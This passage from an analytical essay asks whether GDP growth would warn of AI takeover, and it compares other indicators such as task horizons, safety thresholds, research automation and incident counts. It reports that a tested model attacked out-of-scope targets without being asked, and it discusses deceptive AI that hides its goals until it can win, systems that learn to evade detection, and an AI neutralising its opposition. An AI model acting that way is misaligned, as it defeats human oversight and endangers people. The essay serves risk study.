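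Other explanations don't require investors to be pessimistic about growth. AI might enrich shareholders and leave the households that buy safe bonds expecting to have less. It might also make government debt safer by improving the government's finances, an explanation that Kung, Lustig and Paron discuss in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

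Investors evidently pay attention to AI, but it is unclear what their reaction means. A lasting rise in interest rates of several percentage points across many countries would be worth taking seriously if neither inflation nor war explained it, but low rates are weak evidence that AI is safe.

### Tests of what AI can do

Tests of AI ability do not depend on what investors or customers believe. Forecasters use METR's task horizon more than any other such test. METR collects tasks, mainly in software, and records how long skilled people take to finish each one. It then has AI systems attempt the same tasks and estimates the task length at which each system succeeds half the time. A system with a 60-minute horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour, however long the AI itself takes.

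| Model | Horizon at 50 percent success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (released August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

METR's time horizons grew about 200-fold in the three years to February 2026 while output and productivity looked ordinary, so horizons move before GDP. The values are approximate, and a correction to METR's method in March 2026 lowered recent ones by up to 20 percent.

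The pace is also uncertain. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and from Anthropic were both about four months. Starting from 16 hours, the choice makes a large difference to when AI would reach longer tasks:

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
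|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |

Nobody knows what time horizon would make a system dangerous. A system that completes programming tasks that take a person a month, half the time, might still be poor at persuasion or at hiding its intentions, and METR's tasks weren't designed to measure either. Developers can also train on similar tasks, and Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal research suggests that test scores considerably overstate how useful systems are for real work.

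The measure is also reaching its upper limit, as benchmarks do once models complete nearly every task. METR says that horizons above about 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so forecasters lost precision at about the time the readings began to matter most. Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to make, because somebody has to spend a month on a month-long task to time it.

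The safety frameworks of AI companies address danger more directly. A developer specifies in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and what precautions it will take when a model reaches each level of ability. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, about seven months before it rated Astra Critical.

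But the company writes the threshold, runs the tests, judges the result and can change the rules. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and gave up its earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Outsiders can still learn from a threshold after a company loosens its response, if the company keeps testing against the same standard and publishes the results. Ratings made as a precaution will also produce some false alarms. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so the rating can't show whether a later model is far better at hacking than Astra.

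The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests are more independent. The Institute has reported that AI models' cyber abilities are improving faster than the earlier trend. In September 2026, The Next Web reported the Institute's results for a pre-release version of Astra, tested with OpenAI's filters against harmful hacking switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model, without being asked, attacked targets outside its assigned scope by compromising software they depended on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3 percent. The test is unusually relevant to takeover because it measured both what the model could do and what it was inclined to do. However, it was a simulation, and the Institute could run it only because OpenAI provided the model.

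### AI doing AI research

Of these measures, the automation of AI research might rise first, because developers can use a new model in their own work as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for regulators or customers. If this speeds up their research, they can finish the next model sooner, possibly before customers have the first one.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. By the company's count, Claude "led" under 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, with people still supervising. The share grew at least 26-fold, doubling about every five or six weeks. At that rate it would reach 100 percent in under three months, so either the growth will slow or the index will stop being useful. Observers would then need to know how fast the research itself is moving, for which Anthropic's marker is a sustained twofold speed-up in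 AI progress.

A serious weakness of these measures is that Anthropic decides what counts as leading and used its own models to make the ratings. It also has mixed motives, because a high figure impresses investors but a figure that implies danger might bring regulation. Even figures reported honestly can be hard to compare. Axios quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, as saying in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, but the company's figure for the following September was 90 percent of contributions. The two statements probably measured different things.

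Outside checks help, and METR's investigation at Anthropic is the best so far. It found an acceleration very close to Anthropic's twofold marker. But METR needed 11 weeks inside the company and relied on Anthropic's own index, so outsiders have to trust both METR and Anthropic. Outsiders also learned of the acceleration about a year after it began. If AI could go from useful assistant to dangerous researcher within a year, a check on that schedule would come too late, so someone would have to repeat it every few months or stay in the company.

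A company might double its pace of research using AI systems that reliably do as they are told, so faster research is not by itself a sign of danger. It still bears on risk, because the company's researchers would have half as much time to notice and fix a safety problem before the next model arrived.

### Incidents and signs of deception

The most direct warning would be an AI system caught doing something its developers had tried to prevent. The Hugging Face attack was one example, and cheating on a test or concealing an action from a supervisor are others. Such incidents are evidence about whether developers can control their systems, which revenue and task horizons don't measure. They can also appear early, in weak systems that are bad at hiding what they do.

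The objection is that a capable misaligned system, like the patient AI that Yudkowsky describes, might show no warning signs. One would then expect a clean record from both a safe system and a very dangerous one.

Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a system is safe, a 10 percent chance that it is misaligned and clumsy, and a 10 percent chance that it is misaligned and patient. In a given year, a safe system has a 10 percent chance of causing an incident by accident, a clumsy one has a 90 percent chance of causing one, and a patient one never does. After a year without incidents, the probability that the system is clumsy drops to about 1 percent, while the probability that it is patient rises to about 12 percent. The probability that it is safe also rises, to about 87 percent, but only because the clumsy kind has become less likely.

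Counts of AI incidents could become less reliable if developers punish every visible lapse in training. This might remove the bad behaviour or teach the system to avoid detection, and the count would fall in either case. Counts also depend on how hard people look and whether companies publish what they find, so a rise could come from more dangerous systems or from better monitoring. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, though incidents that do happen are useful warnings.

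### Kokotajlo's conditions and the AI Futures anchors

Kokotajlo's own alternative to GDP isn't a single number. Kokotajlo proposed judging takeoff by the five conditions that hold in his first story, and he gave each a name:

1. Warning shots: smaller failures of AI alignment happen before any catastrophic one, and people can learn from them.
2. Heterogeneity: the important AI systems differ from one another, and aren't all adjusted copies of one trained model.
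3. Risk awareness: many more people are much more worried about AI risk.
4. Multipolarity: many projects share in AI progress, so that a few don't dominate it.
5. Craziness: the world has become strange, with important things happening fast and new technologies upsetting old strategies.

The more fully these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff is by his definition. He admits that they have no precise test, but he would rather do the hard work of sharpening a definition that captures what matters than adopt a precise one that doesn't. He also thinks some conditions might hold without the others.

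Most of the conditions on the list would help people trying to stay in control of AI. Warning shots show them what goes wrong. If the systems differ, a flaw in one may not exist in the rest. Worried governments and companies are more willing to spend money on safety. Many competing projects make it harder for one system to gain a decisive lead, though competition might also tempt developers to cut corners. Craziness is different because it is mainly a sign that the old rules no longer apply.

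The events of 2026 fit some of the conditions. The Hugging Face attack was a warning shot by most standards. The sudden fall in software shares and the two attacks on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Axios also describes, belong under craziness and perhaps risk awareness. The list describes how favourable the run-up to a dangerous moment is, but doesn't measure how near that moment is, so all five conditions could hold with ten years left or with one.

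Kokotajlo uses other measures to forecast timing. He now leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group bases its forecasts on three trends. The first is METR's task horizon, which the group estimated in April 2026 was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The second is coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The third is AI companies' revenue.

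A critic of GDP can still rely on revenue, because the revenue of a few companies can reveal a steep trend years before AI is large enough to affect an economy. The three anchors have different weaknesses: task horizons have a ceiling, uplift figures often come from programmers' own impressions, and revenue doesn't reflect models that a company keeps to itself. If all three sped up together, a single flaw in measurement would be an unlikely explanation, but if they diverged, forecasters would have to work out which one to trust. None of them measures whether people can still control the systems.

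### Disclosure and government monitoring

Several of the earliest indicators already exist, but only inside companies, and the public has been learning less about their models. Axios reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. In April 2026, Axios described the US federal government as requiring no transparency.

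In a speech on 21 May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, discussed recursive self-improvement, in which one generation of AI systems designs the next. According to the AI research newsletter Import AI, he urged governments to treat it as a capability to govern in its own right. He reasoned that the leading company might widen its lead so quickly that outside scrutiny stopped working. He also said that a policy framework that tracked output but ignored survival would be incomplete.

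Leigh's proposal would need figures that no statistical office now collects. A regulator would want to know how much of a company's research its AI systems do, how far its private models are ahead of its public ones, and what incidents it has had. Separate national accounts for AI, which Korinek and McKelvey want, would help measure the size of the industry but would not provide any of this information. Companies would still write the mandatory reports themselves, so inspectors would have to be able to check the records and run their own tests. Inspections would also have to be frequent, since a yearly report would be of little use if task horizons double every four months.

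The table sets the proposals against the four criteria. The entries are judgements, and the first column of them is the least certain.

| Indicator | How early it moves | False alarms | Gaming and range | Visible to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | Before GDP, but only once a system is on sale | Common | Accounting methods differ; no ceiling | Mostly, partly through leaks |
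| AI capital spending | Before the models it pays for | Common in investment booms | Hard to fake; no ceiling | Yes, every quarter |
| Real interest rates | Decades ahead in theory, perhaps never in practice | Common | Very hard to game; no ceiling | Yes, every day |
| METR's task horizons | Years before GDP | Hard to judge, because nobody knows the dangerous level | Developers can train on similar tasks; unreliable above 16 hours | Yes, for models METR can test |
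| Developers' danger thresholds | Around or before release | Some, by design | The company sets and applies the rules; Astra is already at the top level for hacking | Only what the company publishes |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests | Around or before release | Some, since the targets are simulated | Harder to game than a company's own tests | Published results only |
| Automation of AI research | Possibly first of all | Some | The company defines and rates it; a share stops at 100 percent | Very little without inspectors |
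| Incidents and deception | Early for clumsy systems, never for patient ones | Some | Companies can stay silent, and systems can learn to hide | After disclosure |
| Kokotajlo's five conditions | Describe the run-up but don't date it | Hard to judge | No fixed scale | Mostly |

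## What explosive growth would and would not reveal about takeover risk

If growth accelerated while people still controlled AI, they would learn a good deal about how much of the world's work AI was doing, but much less about whether its goals matched theirs.

### What each milestone implies

Growth of 10 percent a year can happen without advanced AI. China kept up about that rate while catching up with richer countries, as Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI point out in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. The United States has no richer economy to copy, so 10 percent growth there, or in the world as a whole, would suggest that a new technology was raising output in many industries at once. Progress in one industry wouldn't be enough. The growth economist Charles Jones estimated in a talk that an infinite supply of software, which makes up about 2 percent of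 US GDP, would make Americans only about 2 percent richer, because everything else they buy would still be scarce.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for roughly estimating how much work AI would have to be doing to produce a given amount of growth. Suppose AI does some tasks at almost no cost and people move to the remaining tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half (so abundant AI output can only partly replace scarce human output), total output multiplies by 1/*f*², where *f* is the share of tasks that people still do. If AI took over half of all tasks, output would quadruple. The table uses this formula to estimate the share of tasks AI must have taken over for each amount of growth, assuming that automation causes all the growth.

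| Milestone | Output multiplies by | Tasks AI has taken over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent a year for ten years | 2.6 | 38 percent |
| 30 percent a year for ten years | 13.8 | 73 percent |
| One four-year doubling | 2 | 29 percent |
| One one-year doubling | 2 | 29 percent |
| Ten one-year doublings in a row | 1,024 | 97 percent |

The real shares would probably be higher, because the formula assumes AI has unlimited capacity on every task it takes over. A one-year doubling requires no more automation than a four-year doubling, but firms would have to do it in a quarter of the time.

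The speed of growth matters because it affects what firms would have to build. A decade of 10 percent growth might come largely from office work, where firms mainly need software and computers. A fourteenfold increase in output would probably also take many more factories, power stations and vehicles. If output doubled every year, people couldn't build these fast enough, so machines would have to build most of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes this as an "industrial explosion", in which robots are used in enough of the economy for its growth to sustain itself. Before then, AI systems could draw up designs and manage the people who build them.

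Output couldn't double every year for long on Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that land and energy leave room for it to grow at least a hundredfold without any improvement in efficiency. Yearly doublings would reach a hundredfold in less than seven years.

The faster growth is and the longer it lasts, the more physical resources a hostile AI could use in a takeover. An AI that already ran robot factories and electricity grids could use them to make weapons, while one confined to data centres would have to persuade or pay people to do physical work for it.

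Very fast growth would also suggest that people were checking little of what AI did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that verification is the hardest bottleneck to remove. Even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent that needed human oversight would hold back growth. If that is right, an economy could not double every year unless people had given up most of that oversight.

None of these milestones shows whether AI systems share human goals, although fast growth would be some evidence that they behave well when people are watching. Erdil and Besiroglu note that companies would be reluctant to deploy AI they couldn't trust, so visibly unreliable systems would keep people in many jobs and slow growth. A boom would therefore be evidence against misalignment that is easy to notice. It would do little to rule out the kind of AI Yudkowsky describes, which behaves well until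 it can win, though Erdil and Besiroglu think there is too little evidence to assume that misaligned systems would behave this way.

### Precedents for a four-year doubling

Christiano expects output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the note by Kokotajlo described earlier, looked for the same four-to-one pattern in past world output. Most of its data comes from economist Bradford DeLong, via Wikipedia.

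Both exceptions he found ended by 3,000 BCE. The earlier one depends on extrapolation from the years before 10,000 BCE. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years and needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double. At that pace, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, but the pattern allows at most 24,000 before a 6,000-year doubling.

The pattern also came close to failing. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. The pattern held because output had doubled over the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

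The pattern has therefore held for about five thousand years, through the Industrial Revolution. This supports Christiano's expectation that growth would speed up in stages. It is weaker support for the four-year milestone, because the exceptions roughly coincide with the spread of agriculture, which may be the closest precedent for a change as large as forecasters expect from AI. Christiano has compared a takeoff that fails his test to the agricultural revolution sped up about 10,000 times.

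In the two exceptions, output doubled roughly four to eight times faster than it ever had before. A world that went straight from doubling every 20 years to doubling in one would speed up twentyfold, which has no precedent in the data. But a takeoff can fail Christiano's test with a much smaller jump, such as from doubling in five years to doubling in one, even though people would have seen years of extraordinary growth.

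All of these accelerations happened in economies whose workers were people. Populations take decades to grow, but a company can copy an AI system as fast as it can obtain chips. They are therefore a weak guide to how quickly the next acceleration would come, and they give no direct evidence about whether people would keep control of AI during one.

### Four ways events could unfold

Suppose world growth rises from 3 percent to 10 and then 30 percent, and people keep control throughout. Anyone who treated the acceleration as a warning of takeover might still have been right to do so, since people may have kept control because the boom frightened them into spending more on safety.

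Growth could follow the same path in a world that ends in a loss of control. Governments and companies could hand more of their work to AI each year, until a system that runs much of the economy stops following instructions. Growth would have given people years to prepare, but the figures would not distinguish this world from the safe one. To tell them apart, people would have to test the AI systems.

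In Yudkowsky's scenario, people lose control of AI without any acceleration in economic growth. Growth could stay flat even if AI were powerful. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short online post, discusses a world in which governments keep powerful AI out of fields such as housing and medicine. It suggests that these barriers probably wouldn't keep AI out of AI safety research, so ordinary growth could hide progress in preventing a takeover as well as progress towards one.

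Finally, growth could accelerate only because AI has already taken over. In Kokotajlo's story of a slow takeoff, growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent soon after a deceptive AI has neutralised its opposition.

His opposite story, in which an AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, could mislead an economist more easily. The AI is better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour, but worse at recognising and handling objects, so it is suited to politics but not to factory work. Kokotajlo suggests that it might neutralise its opposition partly by convincing the government that certain safeguards were enough. An economist watching growth would then see a slow takeoff even though the point of no return had already passed.

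GDP might not record a boom that AI had started for its own purposes. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that world output would reflect AI systems' preferences if the systems could own property and make their own purchases. But if a system built machines for itself without buying or selling anything, statisticians would have little to count. Some forecasters in one survey thought that, in a radically changed world, US GDP might no longer be relevant or the United States might no longer exist.

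### How much an observer should change their mind

An example with illustrative numbers shows what growth figures can add. Suppose an observer puts the chance of dangerous AI within two years at 20 percent. They think growth has a 15 percent chance of visibly accelerating over the next year if danger is near, and a 2 percent chance if it isn't.

Out of 1,000 such situations, danger is near in 200, and growth accelerates in 30 of those. Danger is not near in the other 800, and growth accelerates in 16 of them. Growth therefore accelerates in 46 situations, and danger is near in 30 of them, so seeing an acceleration raises the probability of danger from 20 percent to 65 percent. If growth stays ordinary, danger is near in 170 of the remaining 954 situations, so the probability falls only to 18 percent.

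Ordinary growth is such weak evidence here because the observer expects to see it in most of the dangerous situations too. In the table, the chance of an acceleration when danger is near varies while the other two numbers stay fixed.

| Chance of acceleration if danger is near | Probability of danger after an acceleration | Probability of danger after ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 65 percent | 18 percent |
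| 50 percent | 86 percent | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 92 percent | 2.5 percent |

The last row is close to Christiano's view. If AI too weak to take over almost always transforms the economy first, a year of ordinary growth is very reassuring. But that reassurance depends on already accepting the premise, and ordinary growth can't establish it, because Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky expect ordinary growth too.

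An acceleration is also weaker evidence of danger if it often happens when no danger is near. In the original example, raising the chance of an acceleration without danger from 2 percent to 10 percent lowers the probability of danger after an acceleration from 65 percent to 27 percent. The chance of an acceleration without danger depends mostly on how likely a safe AI boom is, since rebounds and investment booms are easier to recognise.

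Wall Street firms expect the US economy to grow at an ordinary rate of 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027, after 2.6 percent in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). If they are right, an observer who started with the first row's beliefs should revise their estimate from 20 percent to 18 percent, and one who shared Christiano's view should revise theirs to about 2.5 percent.

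### Whether growth will explode at all

Economists disagree about whether AI would produce explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think it has about an even chance of happening this century if AI can do most or all tasks in the economy, and they consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low.

Their main argument is that a country could use its income to build AI workers as well as machines, which would remove the limit that the supply of people puts on growth. Growth would keep accelerating as long as

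returns to research + returns to scale in labour and capital > 1.

A published estimate for the US economy puts the first term at about 0.32, so the second only has to exceed 0.68. Growth would therefore accelerate even if doubling every worker and machine raised output by only about 60 percent.

Explosive growth might also be possible without new inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough computing to match one human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If AI used that computing as well as a person uses a brain, an economy that invested about 20 percent of its output could grow 30 percent a year just by adding AI workers. The brain estimate is very uncertain. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, growth on that scale would be unlikely at those prices, though hardware has been getting cheaper.

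In "Explosive growth from AI automation: A review of the arguments" (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation and people's preference for human services. They judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. They also warned against adding up the objections' chances of success, because several depend on how easily AI output can replace human output. If the replacement is easy, all of those objections fail.

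The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) described this review and Davidson's earlier report as useful thought experiments with a limited method. The most developed reply since then comes from growth economists who emphasise "weak links", essential tasks that can't easily be sped up. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) attributes the main benefit of automation to moving work from people, whose productivity improves slowly, to machines, whose productivity improves quickly. The tasks that people still do then hold back the rest of the economy. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's paper suggests that output would be about 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

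Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a paper whose fastest scenario has growth rising to 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than the paper allows.

Weak links delay the gains from AI more than they limit them. In the formula above, AI that did 90 percent of tasks would raise output a hundredfold. That is growth of about 26 percent a year if it takes 20 years, or about 12 percent a year if it takes 40. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the last tasks will take to automate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that in one recent model, growth can keep accelerating despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

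Whether AI can replace people completely matters even more. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, compares studies of how much AI might add to GDP. Studies that assume AI replaces people only partly estimate gains of about 1 to 45 percent, mostly over ten years. Even a 45 percent gain over ten years would add less than four percentage points a year to growth. Citing a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, the report says the economy would grow 45 percent every year if AI could do everything people do.

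Most economists expect growth far below 30 percent a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey run from October 2025 to February 2026, economists predicted US growth of about 2.5 percent a year. They gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive by 2030 and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of 3.5 percent by 2050, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

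People at AI companies often expect much faster growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

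Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows explosive growth, but argue that five conditions would all have to hold. AI would have to automate tasks quickly across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things it automated. Someone would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest to produce it. AI would also have to speed up research enormously, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little economic damage.

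### Why ordinary growth would leave the risk open

People who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth can still expect it to become very powerful. Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its abilities is already happening. Their doubts are about shops, building sites and investment budgets, which an AI might not need to transform to take over.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the economy's dependence on essential tasks, or "weak links," delays AI's benefits but could speed up its risks. If a factory needs ten machines working in sequence, making one faster doesn't raise output, but breaking one stops production. In Jones's example, a bad actor uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A hostile AI could attack the same targets without anyone directing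 it.

AI research might also speed up while the rest of the economy does not. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helps. Using estimates of how quickly research gets harder, the paper calculates that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared.

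Other bottlenecks might well appear. Cunningham and colleagues list possible shortages of human research judgement, data, and computing for experiments and training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that AI models would have to become cheaper to run as well as more capable. Otherwise the number of automated researchers would stay fixed, and progress could not keep accelerating.

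Erdil and Besiroglu note that computer chip production, energy use and military strength could grow explosively even if people's preference for human services held back world output. If households spent most of their money on care, teaching and other work they wanted humans to do, a country could multiply its drone output many times while its GDP grew modestly.

The reason for slow growth therefore matters when judging takeover risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add no more than 0.66 percent to total factor productivity over ten years, and probably less than 0.53 percent. He thinks AI will struggle with tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. Political manoeuvring is probably one of those tasks, so if he is right, some routes to takeover would be harder. His argument gives little reassurance about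 hacking, where success is easy to check.

Danger from AI could also keep growth low. Destructive cyberattacks would violate one of Moll and Imas's conditions, and companies that caught their AI systems deceiving them might refuse to give those systems more work. GDP would then look much as it would if AI were a modest technology.
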